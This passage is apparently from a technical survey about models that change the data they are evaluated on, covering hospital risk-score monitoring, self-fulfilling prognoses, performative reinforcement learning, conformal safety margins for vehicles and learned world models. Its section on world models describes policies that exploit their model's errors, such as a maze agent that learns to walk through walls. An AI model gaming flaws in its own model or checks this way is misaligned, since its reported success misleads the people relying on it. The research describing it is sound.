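Although nothing altered the outcomes of patients who received no follow-up, a hospital can't reliably monitor the model by computing overall measures, such as the AUC or the misclassification rate, on those patients alone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. These patients are mostly low-risk, and their mix changes with clinicians' trust in the model. If clinicians follow up 90% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% and none of the others, the model's average squared error on the remaining patients is 0.094. If clinicians lose confidence and follow up only 10% of those higher-risk patients, the error rises to 0.118, and the model appears to have decayed even though it hasn't changed.

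The usual correction is to weight each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated, as in the reweighted test for adaptive experiments. If 90% of the 200 high-risk patients receive follow-up, the other 20 each count ten times, and the estimated readmission rate at that score has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The standard error would be 3.5 points if all 200 went without follow-up, and about 35 points if only two did. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that many hospitals treat everyone above a cutoff, which leaves no untreated patients to weight.

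The weights must also match the current treatment rate. In a hospital that used a sepsis warning system called TREWS, clinicians' responses to alerts depended on their earlier experience with the system, so treatment rates can change over time. If clinicians now treat 95% of patients but an analyst still assumes 90%, ten untreated patients will be weighted to represent 100 people instead of 200.

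### Monitoring the outcome at each score

Feng and colleagues propose comparing outcomes among untreated patients with the same score. At a score of 40%, the readmission rate without follow-up is 40% whether clinicians leave 180 patients untreated or 20. This is an invariance test that uses the score in place of the state and covers only one action. Let *q* be the score, *A* = 0 mean no follow-up, and Y(0) be the patient's outcome without follow-up. The test is valid if one of two conditions holds.

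The first is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat must be independent of Y(0), so that

P(Y(0) = 1 | q, A = 0) = P(Y(0) = 1 | q)

Clinicians can break this condition by acting on something the score leaves out, such as whether a patient lives alone. If the hospital records that information, the analyst can match patients on it too.

The second condition, time-constant selection bias, allows clinicians to use unrecorded information as long as its effect doesn't change:

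P(Y(0) = 1 | q) − P(Y(0) = 1 | q, A = 0) = h(q) at all times

Suppose clinicians spot the frailest patients by eye and treat them, so that untreated patients with a score of 40% return at a rate of 30%. If the true risk at that score rises from 40% to 50% and the monitored rate stays 10 points below it, the monitored rate rises from 30% to 40%. The monitored rate is too low, but it rises by the same amount as the true risk. This holds only for differences in probability. In log-odds, the monitored rate rises by 0.44 and the true risk by 0.41.

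The second condition is plausible if clinicians apply their own judgement the same way throughout and the score can add treatments but not cancel them. Even then, it depends on further assumptions about how the unrecorded factor affects risk.

Under either condition, once a new patient's score is known, earlier patients' outcomes must also give no further information about hers. A hospital that retrains its model must therefore use different patients for retraining and monitoring. Neither condition requires every patient to have some chance of going untreated. If few patients have that chance, the test loses power, but its false-alarm rate is still controlled.

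### The sequential procedure

The procedure is a form of the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect faults in production. For shifts in log odds, it works as follows:

1. The hospital collects a starting set of untreated patients, assumes that nothing changed during that time, and fits a curve that predicts the outcome from the score.
2. For each new untreated patient, the monitor subtracts the expected probability from the outcome (1 or 0). It uses a curve fitted only to earlier patients. It also multiplies the difference by the patient's score, which helps to detect shifts that grow with the score.
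3. It adds up these numbers from every possible starting date to the present and keeps the largest total.
4. It simulates outcomes for the same patients many times from the fitted curve. It then sets the alarm limit so that the share of simulated runs with an alarm follows a schedule, such as 10% spread evenly over the monitoring period.

For patients scored at 40%, each readmission adds 0.6 to the simple total and each patient who stays well subtracts 0.4, so the total averages zero if the score is accurate. If the true rate rises to 60%, the total grows by an average of 0.2 per untreated patient and reaches three standard deviations from zero after roughly 54 of them. A hospital with 200 such patients a month would see that many untreated patients in about two weeks if half went untreated, nearly three months if 10% did, and more than two years if 1% did.

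### What the simulations found

The target false-alarm rate in the simulations was 10%. For a model that stayed fixed, the actual rate was too high when the starting set was small and approached 10% as the set grew. It stayed near 10% even when treatment rates changed halfway through. The guarantee is therefore weaker than that of the likelihood-ratio test, which holds for any amount of data but requires a fully specified model.

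For models that the hospital keeps retraining, the rate depended on the type of model and on how the monitor measured shifts:

| Retrained model | Shifts measured in probability | Shifts measured in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | close to 10% | 16% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, recalibrated | 19% | 24% |

The boosted trees never became perfectly calibrated, so the extra alarms partly reflected small but real errors. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring shifts in probability.

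Retraining also delayed alarms after a real change. When the predictors suddenly lost 80% of their effect, retraining postponed the median alarm by 80 observations. When they lost 50%, fewer than half the runs with retraining raised an alarm. This was often because retraining had recalibrated the model before the monitor had enough evidence, in which case a late alarm is harmless.

Clinicians' trust in the model made little difference when risks shifted most among patients with the lowest and highest scores, but when risks shifted mainly among high-risk patients, the delay in detecting the change grew substantially with trust, because clinicians were treating the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it. In another simulation, clinicians started to rely more on unrecorded information at the moment the model decayed, which violated the second condition and cut power by 30%. Feng and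 colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely, but a clinician who notices bad predictions could well react soon afterwards.

They also replayed records from 2,434 surgical patients at a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs, and set the false-alarm rate at 20%. Monitoring began in December 2019. The chart started rising in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. By then the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the department had changed how it gave the drugs. A change in how the drugs are given can break the conditions the monitoring relies on, so the alarm doesn't prove that the model had decayed.

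### Choosing what to monitor and with what data

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, ask which measure a hospital should monitor in the first place. Their readmission model gives each patient two risks, one with a follow-up appointment five days after discharge and one without. They compare three criteria:

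- Average predictive values stay above a threshold. These are the shares of "will return" and "won't return" predictions that would come true if everyone received the treatment in question.
- The same values stay above a threshold in each of several subgroups chosen in advance.
- No predicted risk is overconfident, meaning further towards 0 or 1 than the true risk by more than a set tolerance, for any kind of patient.

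The first criterion is the easiest to explain to a hospital board, since regulators and developers already use it to approve models. The third is the strictest and the hardest to interpret, because a small group of patients can trigger an alarm.

A hospital can test each criterion with ordinary records or with records from patients it randomly assigned to follow-up. The first two criteria require weighting in either case. With ordinary records, the hospital must first study how clinicians assign treatment, and must assume that they act only on recorded information and that every patient has some chance of each treatment. The third criterion needs no weights, because if the predicted risk is right for every kind of patient, the average error is zero whichever of them receive follow-up. With ordinary records, the hospital must still assume that clinicians act only on recorded information, but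 with randomised records it need not.

Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of decay, each starting at patient 500, with a 10% false-alarm limit over 4,000 patients. A naive monitor that ignored treatment detected decay fastest when the whole population shifted, partly because the model's predictive value had already dropped when the hospital deployed it. In other settings, the naive monitor was among the slowest. Of the monitors that adjusted for treatment, the overconfidence check was consistently the most powerful, especially when the decay was small or affected few patients.

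Randomised data sped up detection only when the decay affected patients who received follow-up, who were the minority in ordinary records. When it affected the other patients, detection was slower because randomising left fewer of them to observe. The overconfidence check worked about equally well on both kinds of data, so Feng and colleagues call running it on ordinary records a reasonable choice for this hospital. But the simulated clinicians used only the model's predictions and never unrecorded information, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to randomise.

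### The cost of randomising

The simulation's formulas give an estimate of the harm that makes randomising ethically difficult. If the model predicts that follow-up cuts a patient's risk of readmission from 40% to 10%, the simulated clinicians provide it 86% of the time, compared with 65% under the randomised scheme. If the prediction is right, randomising adds about six readmissions per 100 such patients.

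Leaving some patients untreated for evaluation is less of a drawback when follow-up is scarce. Chen and colleagues point out that a randomised trial can keep the amount of treatment constant, whereas pausing a programme leaves its staff idle. Their method also uses data from the treated group, so it needs fewer untreated patients for the same precision. It reweights treated patients to resemble those who would or wouldn't have had the event without treatment, using risks and treatment effects estimated from the trial. They report that it chose the better of competing models more reliably than an evaluation on untreated patients alone. Averaging the AUCs of the two groups is biased and can favour the worse model.

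| Method | Bias | Delay | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Either direction | Erratic | No patient loses treatment, but the hospital may drop a useful model |
| Overall accuracy on untreated patients | Changes with clinicians' trust | Erratic | None directly |
| Weight by treatment probability | None if the probabilities are known and not extreme | Long if clinicians follow the score closely | None |
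| Untreated patients, score by score | None under either of the two conditions | Long if decay affects patients who nearly all get treatment | None |
| Overconfidence check on ordinary records | None if clinicians use no unrecorded information | Shortest in simulation | None |
| Randomise some patients | None from clinicians' choices | Shorter for the rarer treatment | Some patients miss a useful treatment |
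| Pause the treatment | None from treatment | Short for untreated outcomes | Everyone misses it |

A hospital can also compare patients just above and just below a risk-score cutoff, as a bank can with loan applicants. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) extends this method to models that change over time, where one patient's outcome can affect the next patient's treatment. The method estimates whether acting on the score helps patients near the cutoff, not whether the score is accurate.

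Before adopting any of these methods, a hospital may want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test that gives a yes-or-no answer after a fixed number of cases, and suggests repeating the test because the answer may change.

### Predictions that come true because clinicians act on them

A prediction can also lead clinicians to withhold or withdraw treatment. Fybish and Susnjak describe a mortality model whose forecast leads a team to withdraw life-saving care. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that determines who gets ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, and excludes anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. Patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a predicted survival of 9%, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on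 these records, the prediction falls to 0%.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that the problem also arises when a prediction doesn't change whether a patient dies. Some of these patients would have died even on ECMO, so the prediction affected only how they died. But their records don't show whether ECMO would have helped, so the model is still self-confirming for them.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a harmful model can keep or even raise its AUC after deployment. In their example, a clinic gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and from then on treats only patients with a good forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond better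 to radiotherapy. With illustrative numbers and equal groups, the result might be:

| | Survival before deployment | Survival after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 55% | 45% |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The AUC rises because patients who lost their treatment now die more often, which matches the model's ranking. In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

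A change in AUC still says something if one knows how the clinic treated patients before:

| Patients treated after deployment | Patients treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

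The readmission model belongs in the last row, where its fall from 0.68 to 0.5 is a good sign. The table applies only to a single yes-or-no feature and an unchanged mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it for judging past deployments, not for approving new models.

Calibration isn't a safe guide for monitoring such a model. It can be proved that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every kind of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference. A model that was calibrated before deployment and changes outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, whether it helps or harms. A performatively stable model is no exception, because its forecasts need to match only the data that follow its own deployment. In the radiotherapy example, the clinic would notice that 20% of the patients with fast-growing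 tumours survive instead of 40%. If it then refitted the model, the new forecast of 20% would give it even more reason to withhold treatment.

Feng and colleagues' monitors wouldn't raise an alarm here. The clinic's model forecasts survival with radiotherapy, and 70% of the patients who still receive it survive, as predicted. Patients with a forecast of 40% no longer receive it, so there are no outcomes to compare with their forecasts. The forecasts may all be correct, and the harm comes from a rule that assigns treatment by patients' prognosis instead of by how much the treatment would help them.

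To detect such harm, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of caregivers. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the gold standard, but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also recommend recording how often clinicians follow the model's advice, since a drop in accuracy means something different when clinicians act on most of its warnings than when they ignore them.

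Both papers argue from constructed examples, and van Amsterdam and colleagues also use simulations. The papers show that a model can be both accurate and harmful, but not how many hospitals use such a model.

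## What happens when other agents adapt to the deployed policy?

The hospital monitors assume that a patient's risk with or without follow-up doesn't depend on the rule that assigns it. That assumption fails for drivers, customers and competitors, who learn how a system usually behaves and adjust to it. The transition mechanism then depends on the policy π, so P(s'|s,a) becomes P(s'|s,a;π).

Changing the reactor's gain changes which temperatures occur but not the mechanism. But when other agents adapt to the policy, the same action in the same situation can have a different result after the policy changes.

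### A car that merges

Suppose self-driving cars in a town often have to join a busy lane. A car can wait for a large gap, or it can merge assertively, moving into a small gap and relying on the driver behind to yield. Local drivers get used to these cars, and if the cars merge assertively in a share *p* of cases, a driver yields with probability 0.9 − 0.5*p*. An assertive merge saves 10 seconds if the driver yields and loses 10 seconds if the car has to brake and try again.

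| Share of assertive merges *p* | Drivers who yield | Seconds saved per assertive merge | Seconds saved per merge of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | −2 | −2 |

A model fitted while *p* is 0.1 correctly gives a yielding probability of 0.85 and passes every test on the current log. A planner using it calculates that each assertive merge saves 7 seconds on average and waiting saves nothing, so it always merges assertively. Once drivers have adapted, only 40% yield and the cars lose time. The best share of assertive merges is 0.4.

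The reactor's self-confirming model was wrong about actions that the policy never took. Here the cars take the action regularly, and the model predicts its result correctly, failing only when they take it more often.

### Randomising whole policies

An engineer could choose at random which merges are assertive. This prevents the confounding that would occur if, for example, cars merged assertively only in light traffic. But if she keeps the rate at one in ten, drivers still expect that rate, and she still measures 85%.

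Switching policies at random each day, which worked for the reactor, can fail too. If the cars use *p* = 0.1 on half the days and 0.3 on the others, and drivers adapt slowly, they respond to the average of 0.2. About 80% yield whichever policy is in use, and the engineer concludes that the policy makes no difference. She would get the same result by giving each policy to half the cars in town, if drivers can't tell the cars apart.

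She can measure the response by assigning policies to whole towns at random and waiting for drivers to adapt. Drivers would then yield 85% of the time in towns with *p* = 0.1 and 75% of the time in towns with *p* = 0.3. With only one town, she can use staged deployment, raising *p* in steps and measuring after each one. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers yielding by 5 percentage points, and she needs about 1,000 assertive merges at each stage for that difference to be three standard errors. If she assumes the response is linear and extends the line to *p* = 1, she predicts that about 40% will yield, with a standard error of 14 points.

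How long the engineer waits before measuring matters as much as the sample size. Suppose drivers close a fifth of the remaining gap between their expectation and the cars' actual behaviour every week. One week after the step to 0.2, 84% still yield, so an engineer who measures then underestimates the full response by a factor of five. It takes about ten weeks for 90% of the response to appear.

### Adding habits to the state

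The engineer can restore a fixed mechanism by adding the drivers' expectation to the state. Let *h* be the share of assertive merges that drivers expect. Then

probability of yielding = 0.9 − 0.5 h

h' = h + 0.2 (p − h)

where *h'* is the expectation a week later and *p* is the share that drivers saw during the week. These equations hold under any merging policy, which now affects only the values of *h* that occur. They also predict how a switch to constant assertive merging would unfold. In the first week, the cars would save 7 seconds per merge. The saving would shrink every week, and from the eighth week on the cars would lose time. A pilot lasting a month or two would therefore look like a success.

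But no sensor records *h*, so the engineer has to infer it from how often drivers yield, and an estimate from 100 assertive merges still has a standard error of about 0.07. To learn the coefficients 0.5 and 0.2, she also needs data in which *h* has varied. If the cars have always used *p* = 0.1, the log contains no such variation, and she faces the same lack of excitation as in the reactor example.

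She must also be right about how drivers form their expectations. If they read about a software update in the newspaper, *h* can jump before any car behaves differently, and the second equation fails. Economists know this problem from the Lucas critique.

### People who game a classifier

In strategic classification, people change their own data to get a better decision. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates her symptoms or her lack of support at home because she knows that high-risk patients receive extra follow-up. They note that researchers usually assume that people respond rationally and that their responses mainly change the features, not how features relate to outcomes.

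Suppose applicants with an honest credit score of 60 or more repay their loans and all others default. Anyone can add up to 10 points with tricks that don't affect repayment. If a bank approves everyone who scores at least 60, it lends to everyone whose honest score is at least 50. Nearly all applicants recorded at exactly 60 then default. A cutoff of 70 would select exactly the people who repay, but those with honest scores between 60 and 70 would have to use the tricks to get a loan they deserve.

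The relation between the recorded score and repayment therefore depends on the cutoff. The honest score's relation to repayment doesn't change with the cutoff, but the bank can't observe that score, just as the engineer can't observe drivers' habits.

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a case of performative prediction, so their condition for retraining to converge applies to it. They also show that this condition can't be relaxed.

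### Retraining a policy while the environment responds

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to policies. The environment's transition probabilities and rewards depend on the deployed policy π. The paper defines performatively optimal and stable policies in the same way as for models, with reward in place of loss.

For the merging cars, the stable share of assertive merges is 0.8. Half the drivers then yield, and merging assertively saves no time over waiting, so an engineer who refits the model has no reason to change the policy. The optimal share is 0.4, which saves 1.6 seconds per merge on average. But at that share each assertive merge saves 4 seconds, so an engineer who refits the model there will conclude that the cars should always merge assertively.

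Repeated retraining may not reach the stable policy. If the engineer knows the current yielding rate and always picks the best response, she moves from 0.1 to always merging assertively, then to never doing so, and keeps alternating between the two. If she has only the cars' own records, she gets stuck at "never", because drivers will again be yielding 90% of the time but cars that don't merge assertively can't collect the data that would show it.

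Mandal and colleagues make retraining converge by subtracting a penalty from the reward. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure *d*, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of *d*, which discourages the learner from concentrating on a few actions. In a simplified version for the cars, the engineer subtracts 10*p*² from the predicted saving. Each round of retraining then changes the share from *p* to 0.4 − 0.5*p*, and it converges to about 0.27, where the cars save 1.4 seconds per merge. If she subtracts only 2.5*p*², the share swings between 0 and 1 as before.

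Their proof assumes that a change in *d* changes the rewards by at most ε_r times as much, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times as much. With *S* states and a discount factor γ, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

This requirement is very strong: with ten states, γ = 0.9, rewards that never change, and an ε_p of only 0.01, λ must exceed 1.9 million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy.

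Much smaller penalties worked in the paper's simulations. A learner steered a piece across a grid while simulated followers could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining converged unless the followers responded very sharply to small changes in the learner's policy. When the sharpness of their response was held fixed, retraining converged only if λ was large enough. The experiments used a single small grid, so they don't show how large a penalty a realistic problem would need.

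Learning from records adds a condition, because the learner observes the changed environment only through its own policy. That policy must visit every state and action that the next optimal policy would visit, and not much less often. A car that never merges assertively violates this condition if the next optimal policy would sometimes merge that way.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions:

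- Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the convergence results to a standard model of problems with very many states.
- *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that adapt gradually, like the drivers. It compares retraining methods by how accurate the final policy is, how often the learner must retrain, and how much data each deployment must supply.
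- *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods aim only for stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and looks for the optimal one instead.
- *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the sensitivity assumptions and studies stability for mixtures of policies. It argues that stability in reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from stability in prediction, because learning is much harder when the transition probabilities keep changing.

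### When the other agents are learning too

The formula for the drivers gives one response for each policy, but there may be no fixed response if another company also retrains its cars. Suppose two companies have equally large fleets, and drivers respond to the average of the two companies' shares. If one company raises its share from 0.1 to 0.2 and the other doesn't change, yielding falls from 85% to 82.5%. If the other company copies the change, yielding falls to 80%, and the first company measures twice the effect of its own change. Whether the first company should plan with the larger effect depends on whether the other company will also copy its next change.

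Competition also changes the best policy. If each company knows how drivers respond and picks its best share given the other's, both settle at 0.53 and save 1.4 seconds per merge. At 0.4 each, both would save 1.6 seconds, but either company could gain by raising its share.

Game theorists study a related case in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds in its own interest. Mandal and colleagues note that finding the leader's best commitment is computationally intractable in general for games that unfold over many states. Their framework doesn't require the other agents to be rational, only that the environment respond smoothly to the policy. Another company that retrains on its own schedule may not meet that condition, because its response also depends on what it learned earlier.

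### Updating the plan in small steps

Some recent planning methods use conformal prediction to try to keep a robot or vehicle safe while other agents react to it. Conformal prediction sets an error margin from past errors so that the next error exceeds it with at most a chosen probability. This guarantee requires the next run to come from the same distribution as the past ones. But a new margin changes the vehicle's plan, which changes how pedestrians move, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones.

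Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by limiting how far the pedestrians' response can go. In each round, the vehicle does the following:

1. It carries out the current plan many times and records the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual path in each run. From these it computes *q*, a margin that covers at least 90% of future runs under the same plan, with 95% confidence.
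2. It multiplies the largest planned change in its inputs by a constant β, which limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change.
3. It adds this amount to *q* to get the new margin *r*, and plans a route that keeps at least that much extra distance.

The new plan depends on the new margin and the margin on the plan, so the vehicle has to find both together. If the plan changes by at most L_U for each metre of margin, and κ = β L_U is below 1, there is a simple formula for a margin that is being reduced:

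new r = (q + κ r) / (1 + κ)

In a simulated flight among five other quadcopters, the margin started at 8 metres, *q* was about 1.3 metres and κ was 0.6. The planner first cut the margin to 3.8 metres, rather than straight to 1.3 metres. After five rounds, the margin was about 1 metre.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each new plan is safe with at least 90% probability, at the chosen confidence, if the limit on the response is correct, the planner finds a feasible route, and the starting margin is safe. They also prove that the margins converge if κ is below one third. The quadcopter test doesn't meet that condition, but its margin still settled.

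In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the margin settled at about 0.78 and the pedestrian stayed within it in about 90% of runs throughout. A method that recalibrated every round without allowing for the pedestrian's response failed in nearly all runs in the early rounds, then recovered. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence for the method because every method tested avoided all collisions, and the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid them.

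Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set no advance limit on how much other agents respond. Their vehicle deploys a plan, measures the errors, moves its margin most of the way to the value calculated from them, and repeats until the margin stops changing. They prove that this process converges if a change in the distribution of paths, once the margin and plan are updated, causes a smaller change in the next distribution. The safety guarantee covers only the final plan.

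In their simulations, a run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. All figures are percentages.

| Margin | Collisions, two agents | Success, two agents | Collisions, three agents | Success, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 57.0 | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| Calibrated once | 0.0 | 90.5 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Recalibrated each round | 0.5 | 96.5 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
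| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained | 1.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

The margin that was calibrated only once was too large with two agents and too small with three. With three, the true position fell outside the margin 40% of the time, against a target of 10%. The third method's margins for three agents appeared to converge after four rounds, but they started changing again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

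*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) also limits the response in advance, for teams of cooperating robots. Robots on the same mission affect each other, so their errors aren't independent. The method therefore computes one score per mission for each type of robot, and this score can allow for a set number of failures, such as one robot in five. For a 10% failure rate at 95% confidence, the method needs at least 29 missions per round. With fewer, a margin that fails too often could too easily look safe by luck.

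### Limiting the response or measuring it

Cherenson and Panagou distinguish methods that guarantee safety after every update from those that guarantee only convergence. To compare the two in the merging example, suppose an assertive merge is acceptable only if at least 70% of drivers yield, so the true limit on *p* is 0.4.

An engineer who assumes that yielding falls by at most 1 point for each point of *p* can safely go from 0.1 to 0.25. She measures 77.5% there, which allows a step to 0.325. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 0.4, and the cars never break the rule. If she assumes a limit of 0.3 points instead, when the true figure is 0.5, her first step takes the cars to *p* = 0.6, where only 60% yield. She learns from the new measurement that her assumption was wrong, but only after the cars have been unsafe.

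An engineer who only measures can set *p* to 0.1 and then 0.2 and extrapolate linearly. She predicts 70% yielding at 0.4, with a standard error of about 4 points, so she should stop before 0.4. She doesn't need to know in advance how strongly drivers will respond, but their response must be smooth. If drivers lose patience abruptly at 0.3, the earlier stages won't reveal it. Each stage must also last until drivers have adapted, and she needs a way to rule out the effects of outside changes, such as comparing the results with those from other towns. Any harm done at one stage has to be tolerable and preferably reversible, because drivers who have learned to distrust the cars may not start yielding again when she lowers *p*.

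A worst-case calculation of the limit can be useless. The formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gives a β of about 190 in their car and pedestrian simulation, even if the two never come closer than the required 0.8 metres. Changing the car's speed by 0.1 metres per second would shift the car by at most half a metre over the five simulated seconds, but the calculation would allow for a 19-metre shift in the pedestrian's path. The researchers acknowledge that such limits can be overly conservative, and suggest estimating the response from plans computed with a range of margins. This still requires measuring how people respond to those plans, and the estimate is reliable only for the range of plans tried.

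The modeled pedestrians also react only to where the car is and what it is doing, not to how these cars have behaved in the past. The proof assumes that a pedestrian starts each run in the same state under the old plan and the new one. That assumption fails if pedestrians learn over several weeks that these cars always stop, and begin to step out in front of them. The planner would then have to include the pedestrians' habits in the state and limit how fast those habits can change too.

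## Do learned world models hold up under the policies trained or planned inside them?

Developers usually test a neural world model on recordings held out from its training. A model can predict these recordings well and still mislead a planner, because they come from the same earlier policies as the training data. A planner or a policy trained inside the model chooses its own actions, and favours those for which the model predicts the most reward.

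### Model exploitation

A plan's predicted score can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it, and an optimiser selects for both. Suppose a planner compares 10 plans that are all worth 0 points, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The model looks unbiased on plans picked at random, but the highest of the 10 estimates will be about 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 plans it will be about 3.2, so the overestimate grows as the planner searches more plans.

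Researchers call this model exploitation. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give the example of an agent in a maze that learns to pass through walls because its model wrongly allows it. They cite earlier theoretical work by some of the same researchers for the claim that exploitation is essentially unavoidable in imperfect models.

A system that acts on its model's optimistic error soon collects data that contradict the error, but a policy trained inside a frozen model gets no such correction. It can act on the error for any number of imagined steps, and the error shows up only when the policy is deployed.

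Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two common defences that use disagreement among models as a sign of uncertainty. MOPO lowers the predicted return where the models disagree, and MOReL ends an imagined run when uncertainty passes a threshold. Both keep the policy close to the recorded data, so they do nothing about pessimistic errors elsewhere. To correct those errors, Kumar and Becker instead gave a bonus to models that predict higher returns.

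A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give better control. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, call this an old lesson, which model-based reinforcement learning knows as objective mismatch. They surveyed the tests that developers run on world models for robots and other physical agents. In the roughly forty works most likely to make claims about decisions, the commonest evidence was accuracy on recorded video and the final success of a policy. About a dozen works checked whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly. Essentially none reported what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap:

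gap = return the model predicts for the policy optimised inside it − that policy's real return

In the example with 10 plans, the gap averages 1.5 points. Yu and colleagues took their counts from the metrics in their own survey tables and say that a systematic audit has yet to be done.

### Policy confounding

A model can also learn a false rule from an agent's habits. Miguel Suau, Matthijs Spaan and Frans Oliehoek named this problem policy confounding in 2023. In one of their environments, a maze with two possible goals, the agent sees a coloured signal at the start that indicates which goal gives the reward. At first it has to remember the colour. Once it has learned the shortest route to each goal, it always takes one path after a green signal and the other after a purple one, so it can identify the right goal from its position alone and forget the signal.

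They then put ice in the middle of the maze, so that the agent could slip from one path to the other. After slipping, an agent that relies on its position heads for the wrong goal. Its rule was correct on every trajectory that its policy normally produced, and more practice with that policy could only have strengthened the rule.

A world model trained on such an agent's records can learn the same shortcut. Suppose the agent ends up on the "wrong" path in one recorded run out of 100. A model that predicts the reward from position alone is right in 99% of held-out runs, and a model that also uses the signal is right in all of them. If ice makes the agent slip onto the "wrong" path half the time, the position-only model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the other model's stays at 100%.

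Unlike the hidden wind that made the invariance test give a wrong result, the signal here is in the log, but the network has learned to ignore it. Logging more variables therefore doesn't help. The developers need runs in which position and signal disagree, which they can get by sometimes starting the agent on the other path or forcing it across.

### Four sets of policies

Yu and colleagues propose testing a world model on four sets of policies:

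- The behaviour policies produced the training data.
- The anchor policies are fixed and range from weak to strong.
- The shifted policies take the system into states that the training data cover poorly.
- The optimised policies come from planning or training inside the world model itself.

The reactor example shows why one set isn't enough. The table compares the real running cost with the cost that the engineer's wrong model predicts, both in multiples of the noise variance. The gains for the anchor and shifted policies are only illustrative.

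| Policy set | Gain | Predicted cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Anchor | 0.5 | 6.0 | 18.2 |
| Shifted | 2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Optimised | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The model is self-confirming, so its optimised policy is the one already in use and its exploitability gap is zero. But it underestimates the costs of the other two gains and ranks a gain of 0.5 ahead of a gain of 2, when the real order is the reverse. Conversely, a model can rank every fixed policy correctly and still have a large exploitability gap, because an optimiser may reach states that none of the fixed policies visit.

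If a developer runs anchor and shifted policies both in the model and in the real environment, the results support claims about how accurately the model predicts and ranks those policies' values. The same comparison for an optimised policy measures the gap between model and environment only for that optimiser and search budget, and a stronger optimiser may find worse errors.

Yu and colleagues say that logs support a claim about an intervention only if they cover the actions in question and nothing unrecorded influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Otherwise, the developer has to bring the system to the same state several times, carry out a different sequence of actions each time, and compare each result with the model's prediction. A simulator can return to exactly the same state, but on a real robot the developer can only approximate it, for example by putting the objects back in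 their places on a table.

Yu and colleagues reserve the strongest interventional claims for branches that someone executed with direct control of the actions. This excludes world models trained on videos of people, where a second network infers the actions from the images. In that case, a successful test supports the whole chain of networks, not the world model alone.

For real robots, they suggest a minimum of a few such matched branches, three to five anchor policies of clearly different strength, and a trial of the plans the model scores highest. They admit this is much weaker than the full protocol. Elsewhere, they give an example pass mark, which is to put 75% of policy pairs in the right order. Four policies make only six pairs, so a model that ranked them at random would pass one time in six. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, which would reveal this weakness.

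### Do world models reproduce how a policy fails?

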